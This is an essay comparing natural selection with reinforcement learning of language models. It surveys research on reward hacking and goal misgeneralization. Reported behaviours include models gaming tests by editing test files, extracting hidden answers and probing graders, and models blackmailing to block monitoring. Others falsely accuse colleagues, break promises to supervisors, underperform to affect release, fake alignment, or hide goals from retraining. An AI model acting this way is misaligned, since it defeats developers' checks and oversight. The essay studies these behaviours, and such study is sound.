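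Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail. In one of the passing attempts, the model spent 3,000 tokens on a wrong approach before starting again. Training raises the probability of those 3,000 tokens with a weight of 1.73/10,000 each, the same weight it gives the 7,000 tokens that led to the answer. A failed attempt might contain 9,990 sensible tokens and a slip in the last line, and training lowers the probability of all of them. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

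Useful habits still become more common over many attempts, for the same reason that useful alleles do. A turn of phrase that doesn't affect the answer is equally common in passing and failing attempts, so training raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts. Suppose attempts in which the model checks its work pass 35% of the time, and other attempts pass 25% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 325 attempts of each kind, by the same statistical standard that gave 32,600 children on each diet.

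A training run can include millions of attempts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a figure of 5.3 million for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If each attempt provides one bit, the total is far above Worden's limit of 80,000 bits for the human brain over two million years. But even 5.3 million bits is very little for a model with billions of weights. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gave it at most 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with 3 million adjustable numbers worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights.

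Training on final answers is therefore as sparse as selection in one respect, since a single number covers thousands of decisions. The signal gets sparser as developers give models longer tasks. But it arrives after minutes or hours rather than decades. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also made 16 attempts at each question in a training step, all from the same starting point. Each person lives only once, so differences in reproductive success reflect people's circumstances as well as their genes.

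### Feedback on every token or every step

During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Each prediction gets its own score. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/4, the penalty is $-\log_2(1/4)$, or 2 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prediction can provide up to about 17 bits, while a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit for an entire attempt.

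Reinforcement learning can improve language models quickly, sometimes within ten training steps, even though rewards provide few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that these bits are enough because they all concern the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting the next token has little to do with, say, solving equations. But the rewards only help a model that can already solve some of the problems, so they could never teach a model language from scratch.

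That analysis assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. If it doesn't, the same reasoning implies that a little feedback could be enough to aim a capable model at the wrong thing. The analysis also points to a difference between selection, which had to build hunger and sexual desire out of mutations, and reinforcement learning, which mostly changes how often a model uses abilities and habits it got from pretraining.

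Developers can also reward intermediate steps. If a grader rates each of an attempt's 50 steps separately, a dead end can lose marks even when the final answer is correct. *sft v rl* (2025), a personal blog post, notes that rewards for individual tokens could provide information in proportion to the length of the attempt, so sparse feedback is a design choice rather than a basic limit of reinforcement learning. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes a similar complaint about how research agents are trained. The agents spend 5 to 30 minutes on a task and leave detailed logs of where and why they went wrong, but training reduces all of this to one number.

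Richer feedback makes credit assignment easier, but it doesn't necessarily lead to fewer proxies. Developers who reward individual steps have to decide what a good step looks like, and the model may learn to produce that appearance, much as a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to chase them. A grader that favours tidy, confident reasoning will encourage it whether or not the reasoning is sound. Natural selection produced drives for intermediate goals, which made up for its sparse signal. Developers who write intermediate rewards do something similar, so their models also learn from substitutes for the final result.

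The simulated agents that Abrantes and colleagues trained avoided this problem because their reward at every step counted living relatives, which was very close to what mattered. Developers rarely have such an accurate measure of whether a chatbot is helping someone, and even more rarely have one they could apply to every sentence.

### Blind search and gradients

Mutations are random with respect to what would help an organism, while gradient descent calculates a useful change for every weight. Gradient descent might therefore produce the intended goal where random mutation would produce only a crude substitute. Researchers can test part of this idea with evolution strategies, a family of training methods that imitate selection.

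An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of a network and adds different random noise, $\epsilon_i$, to all the weights of each copy. It scores each copy on its overall performance and then moves the original weights toward the noise that went with high scores:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \, \epsilon_i$$

where $z_i$ is how many standard deviations a copy's reward is above or below the average and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. For example, suppose the noise in one weight is +1, 0 and −1 in three copies, and the copies score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their values of $z$ are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the sum divided by three is 0.82, and the weight goes up.

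Copies don't get credit for individual tokens, just as genes don't get credit for individual meals. Yet the average update follows the gradient of the reward, smoothed over the noise. This is very close to Lande's equation for a population whose traits all have the same genetic variance and no genetic covariance. Selection and gradient descent can therefore move in much the same direction, but selection needs far more trial and error to find it.

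*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this trial and error to train language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using 30 copies. Earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights, and many researchers assumed that the method would take too much computation for large language models. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, another policy gradient method. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither policy gradient method got it above 0.5%.

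A second experiment is more relevant to proxies. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color" the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks. With GRPO, the model sometimes exploited this flaw in the measurement to get a high score, which is known as reward hacking. It produced short strings of nonsense symbols. This happened when the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour was weak or absent, and a stronger penalty prevented it. The evolution strategy earned similar rewards without any such penalty, and the researchers saw no reward hacking.

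Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO explores by choosing each token partly at random, so an attempt can stumble on a symbol that scores well, which training then reinforces. The evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly different networks, so a trick that fails when the weights change slightly will score badly in most of them. They present their account of the mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The result comes from one model on one simple task, with four runs per setting.

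Even if they are right, this protects only against tricks that stop working when a network's weights change slightly. A liking for sweetness works in people with very different genomes, and a habit of flattery could likewise survive small changes to the weights.

Later research is less favorable to evolution strategies in other ways. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes the earlier study for using mostly a single dataset and for not thoroughly examining how models deteriorate as training continues. Ba and colleagues found that forgetting isn't inevitable, and think overfitting to the training set explains it better. In their tests, GRPO improved single-try accuracy more than the evolution strategy did with the same amount of computation.

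The evolution strategy did better when a model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one to succeed. In the easier of two training settings, GRPO made models worse than they were before training, with both 16 and 32 tries, in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate on solutions the model already favours, which makes other correct solutions harder to reach. It might also concentrate on a proxy that the model happens to favour early in training.

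The direction of the search could matter as well as the method. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a flawed reward is only part of the problem, and that hacking begins when updates turn away from the directions in which the model would normally learn. It proposes training briefly on clean examples, finding the main directions in which the weights move, and keeping later reinforcement learning close to them. Doing this substantially delayed reward hacking. The constraint is a little like a population's inability to evolve in a direction where it has no genetic variation, except that developers choose the directions.

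A more precise search is only better at raising the score, so its precision is a poor reason to expect fewer proxies. Precision helps most once developers know about a proxy and have changed the score to penalise it.

### Goals that a model can already represent

Early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them raised more children because they wanted to spread their genes, and selection could not strengthen that desire. A pretrained language model, however, has been trained on many descriptions of kindness, honesty and helpfulness. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes this as the most important difference between evolution and AI training.

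According to the author's reply to a comment on the post, selection could have made people want inclusive fitness only if people sometimes already wanted it, made plans to achieve it, carried them out and did better as a result. Some genetic variants would also have had to make all of this more likely. But people never wanted inclusive fitness to begin with. In a language model, however, training strengthens whatever internal process produced the rewarded answer, including a concern for kindness if that is what produced it.

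The author therefore recommends prompting a model to play a kind character before rewarding its answers, while it is still too weak to reason strategically about its own training. The model would then answer questions because it wants to help, so later training in mathematics would strengthen that wish along with its skill.

One commenter doubts that a missing concept explains the human case. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. A desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have been an excellent proxy for fitness, yet it never came to dominate human motivation. The commenter feels worse imagining 100 grandchildren than imagining a couple, and says that a desire to read books guides everyday behaviour more than any thought of descendants does. Perhaps ancestral humans couldn't plan well enough, or evolution could only adapt existing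 drives. The commenter expects similar obstacles in AI training, although there are fewer steps between a network's weights and its concepts than between genes and human goals. The post's author concedes that the theory fits the case of grandchildren but may not explain it better than other theories do.

Robson's small-sample problem is one such explanation, because it applies even to people who know they want grandchildren. This problem is also less severe for a pretrained model, because its training data contains a great deal about which actions help people.

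Representing a goal still doesn't mean adopting it. Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness but don't usually try to maximize it. The comparison is imperfect, because biologists learned the concept after their drives were in place, whereas a language model has the concept of kindness before reinforcement learning begins. But pretraining also supplies the concepts of tests, graders and high scores, as Turner conceded when he revised his argument about reward. Some other goals are also very similar to kindness, such as writing things that users will rate as kind.

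Suppose that after pretraining, a model that writes software aims for a correct program in 90% of its attempts and aims only to pass the tests in the other 10%. If both aims lead to a pass equally often, training doesn't systematically favour either. Now suppose that aiming for a correct program leads to a pass 50% of the time, while aiming only to pass the tests does so 60% of the time because it also exploits gaps in the tests. If we simplify training by assuming that each round makes an aim more common in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio between the two aims shifts by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 12 rounds they are about equally common, so a modest flaw in the tests has cancelled the large head start that pretraining gave the intended goal.

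The post's author recognizes other limits. If a model already reasons strategically about how to get good marks, training will strengthen that reasoning, whatever goal it serves. The model's concept of kindness may also differ slightly from ours, and in a very powerful system a slight difference could be disastrous. The author would therefore train for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, believing that even a roughly corrigible system would avoid actions that might make its errors worse. Another commenter replies that corrigibility could have as many proxies as kindness.

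### Breeders and developers

Developers can read what a model writes, change its reward and train it again, whereas nobody intervened when human drives stopped leading to as many children. In this respect, developers are more like animal breeders than like natural selection.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this comparison in *The selfish machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that AI development in a competitive market meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so AI systems will tend to become selfish and power-hungry. Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same conditions but has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They think selection favours selfishness when it is blind, not when people control which individuals reproduce.

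Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems as domesticated because people currently control which ones get built, released and retired. They think domesticated systems can still be unsafe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they began copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

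Domestication has limits even when breeders know what they want. In his summary of *The selfish machine*, Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of breeding, and that dogs still bite. Those animals inherited a drive for self-preservation from wild ancestors. Language models have no such ancestors, but they learn mostly from text written by people who have that drive.

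Breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance. Potato varieties, for instance, have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich accept that developers understand the inner workings of neural networks similarly poorly, but they don't think this makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich may be right about selfishness, but the argument from human evolution is about proxies, which don't have to be selfish. This also matters for the objection that a system that understood how its developers select among models might hide any trait they would remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection may assume what it is supposed to prove. But a system could have a reason to hide any goal that retraining would change, even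 an unselfish one, such as keeping a particular server online. Boudry and Friederich set aside the broader argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because that argument doesn't depend on natural selection.

A breeder can also select for a purpose only as far as they can tell which individuals serve it. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Developers share the breeder's disadvantage, because their score can fail to match what they want. Natural selection doesn't rely on a measure of reproduction that could be wrong, because a gene either leaves more copies or it doesn't.

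Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power became much safer despite commercial competition. Passengers, regulators and courts punished failures in these industries. But a plane crash is hard to miss, while a user may be pleased with an AI's flattering answer and never find out it was wrong.

Developers can look for such failures during training. Many developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models to train language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They had another language model periodically read samples of the output and write penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to reward.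 A judge applied these penalties to every answer. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and led to better results on the benchmarks.

Without the penalties, those habits spread to most answers, and even to the reasoning the model wrote before answering, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so correcting known flaws once was not enough.

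Human evolution had no equivalent of this process, in which an observer notices a harmful proxy and changes the reward before training ends. The process can still miss habits that the inspecting model fails to detect, and the outside benchmarks have flaws of their own.

### Fewer proxies or different ones

Prior knowledge can make proxies less likely when the intended goal already produces the model's good behaviour and the score doesn't favour a rival goal. Supervision can also do this when somebody can detect the rival goal and change the score.

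The timing of a correction also matters. Suppose the developers in the software example close the gaps in their tests after 12 rounds, so that both aims now lead to a pass 50% of the time. The model stops shifting toward merely satisfying the tests, but it still has that aim in about half of its attempts. To reverse the shift, the developers need tests that the model fails more often when it aims merely to satisfy them. If that aim led to a pass only 40% of the time, restoring the original proportions would take about ten more rounds.

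Denser feedback and a different search method mostly change which proxies a model acquires. Training on final answers encourages whatever usually accompanies a passing answer, and step-by-step rewards encourage whatever the grader scores highly. An evolution strategy may avoid tricks that depend on exact weights, but it can keep a proxy that still works when the weights change slightly. Dense feedback would make proxies less likely if it measured the intended goal itself, but then the measurement's accuracy would matter at least as much as its frequency.

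The specific drives humans have are therefore a poor guide to those a language model would develop. Selection could favour desires for sweet food and sex because people had bodies and acting on these desires led to more children. A language model's training is more likely to favour drives towards things that go along with high reward, such as passing tests and winning users' approval.

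## What networks trained by reward have learned to pursue

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. By the end of training, its code nearly always passes. The model may have learned to pursue what its developers wanted, a program that works. It may instead pursue the reward itself, as a person who cared only about fitness would pursue fitness. Or it may have learned to pursue several proxies for reward, as people did for fitness, including a drive to make tests pass whether or not this earns reward. We can't tell which from its training record, because all of these would have earned a high score.

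The differences appear when the tests, the reward and the developers' intention no longer agree:

| Situation | A model that wants a working program | A model that wants reward | A model with a drive to pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the tests demands a wrong answer | Writes correct code and fails the test | Writes code that passes | Writes code that passes |
| A reviewer now sets the reward and cares only about short code | Writes a working program | Writes short code, even if it fails | Makes the tests pass |
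| Nobody will score the work | Writes a working program | Unclear | Makes the tests pass |

Most studies of cheating correspond to the first row. They can show that a model isn't pursuing what its developers intended, but not whether it seeks reward or has a drive to pass tests, because both kinds of model would cheat in the same way. Telling them apart requires a test like the one in the second row, where the model learns that the scoring has changed. In the last row, a reward-seeking model has no reward to pursue, although it might behave as before in case it is still in training.

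Some results may not involve a goal. A model might form a habit of adding a line of code that skips difficult tests, because that line often came before reward, and keep adding it even where it achieves nothing. A model might also cheat because something in its prompt suggested cheating, and stop when the wording changes. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the model finds new ways to get the same result when the usual way stops working.

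### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris drew similar distinctions in what they called the behavioral selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that it concerns "cognitive patterns", roughly whatever inside a network drives its choices. Some consequences of a pattern's actions affect the pattern itself. In the software example, the code passes the tests, the network receives a reward, training strengthens the pattern, and the pattern still influences behaviour after release. We should most expect the finished system to contain the patterns whose actions are best at bringing about their own influence after release.

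Three kinds of pattern are good at gaining influence over a model's behavior after release. Fitness-seekers want that influence, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power, so they seek influence as a means. Kludges are collections of drives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn a high reward. Human drives look like a kludge, whereas a person who would trade everything for more copies of her genes would be a fitness-seeker.

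Since all three kinds behave similarly during training, something other than the score must determine which one appears. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen suggests simplicity might favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal covers every situation. Schemers also need to keep reasoning that reward serves their long-term goal. This reasoning never changes what they do in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. These are guesses about what is easy for networks to learn, and evolution produced a kludge in squirrels instead of a single goal.

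The developers' intended goal isn't on this list, because a model that refuses to cheat earns less reward wherever cheating pays.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the account leaves out a model's reflection on its own aims, which might matter most. It also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want. The account describes the patterns that do best, but a real process may produce less successful ones, as when simulated agents evolved a wasteful liking for movement.

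### Coins, mazes and keys

The first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization used small networks that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

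The reward function had no flaw in this case, because it gave reward only for coins. But getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

To distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, $\tau$. One is that the agent was trying to reach some goal, and the other is that it was following a policy with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in new conditions and yet, on average,

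$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the probability of the path under the first explanation and the right side is its probability under the second. They tried this on a small grid. When an agent went to the square where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, the probability was 7%. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers inferred the goal from what the agent did.

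When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. An agent that always ran right could still have earned at least 98% of the available reward there, so losing 2% or less of the reward was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

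Other proxies were harder to remove. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not indicated whether the reward depended on colour or shape.

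The agent trained on the keys-and-chests game comes closest to having human-like drives, because it learned to pursue keys, a proxy that was a useful step towards the reward. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

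*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training on levels with few keys doesn't stop an agent from learning to like keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so such an agent behaves almost like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. If later rewards lose 1% of their value at each step, a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by 18%. Training can penalize a liking for keys only if it includes levels where collecting extra keys lowers the agent's reward.

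The word "goal" fits these agents' behaviour well, since they did more than repeat a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent was heading for by giving it levels where it could walk through the end wall. It went through and kept going right all 114 times. But the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chose actions.

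But Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the networks planned, and the networks had no memory of earlier moves. They also had no way to represent a reward except through what was on the screen. A language model could become a reward-seeker in a sense that these networks could not, because its training text describes graders, scores and training.

### Cheating on software tasks

Current language models sometimes cheat so much that it is hard to measure their abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about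 the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts. Treating them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers reliable.

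The model used methods that the tasks ruled out, so it wasn't doing what the task designers intended. It also used different methods in different tasks, which makes a single fixed habit unlikely. However, METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the prompts may explain some of the cheating. It is also unclear from the cheating whether the model was pursuing a high score or just a finished task.

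METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In an assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

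Learning to cheat can change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned low-stakes reward hacks from demonstrations and then found new ones in unfamiliar environments. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in models trained by reinforcement learning on production coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

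Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a simpler setting. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model 103 programming problems with tests deliberately written to fail correct programs. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: stopping the program before the tests ran, or recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

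The researchers then put the models in new scenarios. In one, a trading assistant could increase its own influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking financial rules. In another, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor the model. Misaligned behaviour increased as models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to.

Adding a short instruction to the training prompt prevented most of this. The instruction said that the model's only goal was to pass the tests, and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but in the new scenarios they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

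The reward favoured the same acts with and without the instruction, so reward alone can't explain what the models learned. One explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the others. Similarly, selection for appetite can make a population bolder when the two traits are genetically linked. Unlike the genetic link, the link between cheating and other bad conduct seems to depend on what the model treats as allowed.

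Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of all four runs scoring higher than all five. The documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned before it learned to cheat, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference between the two groups of runs remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

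A model's stated opinion of cheating therefore poorly predicted how cheating would change it. Documents did affect that change when they created a new association. Models given documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views also adopted those views when they learned to cheat.

The cheating is weak evidence about the models' goals, because the prompt had suggested it. The spread of misalignment to other scenarios is more informative, since it appeared without those hints and is too broad to be a habit of skipping tests. It also doesn't look much like reward-seeking, because these models had never been rewarded for accusing a colleague. The evidence for inoculation is less settled. Jose and Stastny report that another group reproduced the spread of misalignment but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

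### Reasoning about the grader

A model needs some idea of what earns reward in order to pursue reward itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can look for such ideas there. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published a study of reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They looked for what they called metagaming, reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model asked to fix code might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

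Metagaming became more common during training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that its alignment might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

Reasoning about evaluation also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its reasoning about evaluation increased a lot over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would prevent release.

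Thinking about a grader doesn't necessarily lead to cheating. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments throughout this period. Some of the examples may also have a more innocent explanation. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines the published transcripts sceptically. One transcript comes from a test that asks the model whether a question is part of its developers' oversight, which the model can't answer without thinking about oversight.

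Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding assistant, and in about three in 10,000 ChatGPT responses. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention evaluation much more often than those of earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

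*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles the second row of the table. The researchers could not simply tell a model in its prompt what the grader wanted, because some models recognized this as a test. One model chose what the users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and textbooks about a fictional world. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used a given style, $f$:

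$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of programs in style $f$, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. The result is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the users. It is zero for a model with a fixed habit, because that model writes the same way in both worlds.

Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of the o3 training run, again before safety training. They compared the model's preference for the grader with its preferences for users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the relative preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

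They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. When a late version of the model believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the larger change came from believing the grader wanted honesty.

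Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that trick.

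This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. Jose and Stastny's experiment also shows that training on synthetic documents can affect a model in ways that don't show in its answers. However, the early and late versions of o3 were trained on the same documents, so a bias in the documents would not easily explain why the gap grew.

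Højmark and colleagues also mention a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests the representation had been helping it earn reward, whether or not the model mentioned the grader in its reasoning.

### Reward-seeking compared with human drives

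A reward-seeking model would differ from most people, who follow the drives evolution gave them rather than pursue reproductive fitness itself. Few men donate sperm, though it could give them more children, and people enjoy diet soda even when they know it has no calories. If models followed this pattern, they would acquire drives, such as a drive to pass tests, and keep them after passing tests stopped earning reward. The late version of o3 instead changed its behaviour when it concluded that the grader rewarded something different.

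Reward-seeking would therefore be evidence against using the human case to predict what models will want. Even so, a model that keeps its promises only when it expects a reward still lacks the honesty its developers were trying to teach. Language models may differ from humans in seeking the training signal itself because they already know about graders when reinforcement learning begins.

But o3's behaviour also resembles the human desire for status. A person who wants respect will change what she does when her community starts to honour something else. A model might similarly have acquired a drive for approval, a proxy for reward, which would make it sensitive to a grader's wishes without making it care about the reward itself. It might also seek approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

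Redwood Research describes a possible way to tell some of these motives apart, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if this means that nobody will ever release it. A model that wants people's approval or wants to be released might leave the setting alone. However, the model may not believe the offer. If developers then train it to behave well in such tests, it may simply learn to distrust them.

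### Cases where the intended goal generalized

Some trained systems keep pursuing the intended goal in new conditions. The clearest example is the CoinRun agents that had trained with coins in different places, but their trainers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that needed less help. Its agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there. It learned to go for the coin, but it needed access to the new kind of level, which developers won't always have before releasing a system.

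Some results for language models are also encouraging. Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in the same programming problems and trained some models on them, and these models did not become more misaligned. The o3 model also improved in some ways between the late stage of reinforcement learning and its release. In a test that tempted it to falsify safety records, the share of dishonest responses fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.

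The improvement wasn't uniform. In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would prevent release, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even where o3 became more honest, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether its motives had improved or it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

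Good behaviour is weak evidence of a good goal when it also earns reward. A model gives better evidence when it keeps a promise that it believes its grader wants broken. The early version of o3 did this 60% of the time, although Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made it more honest than usual.
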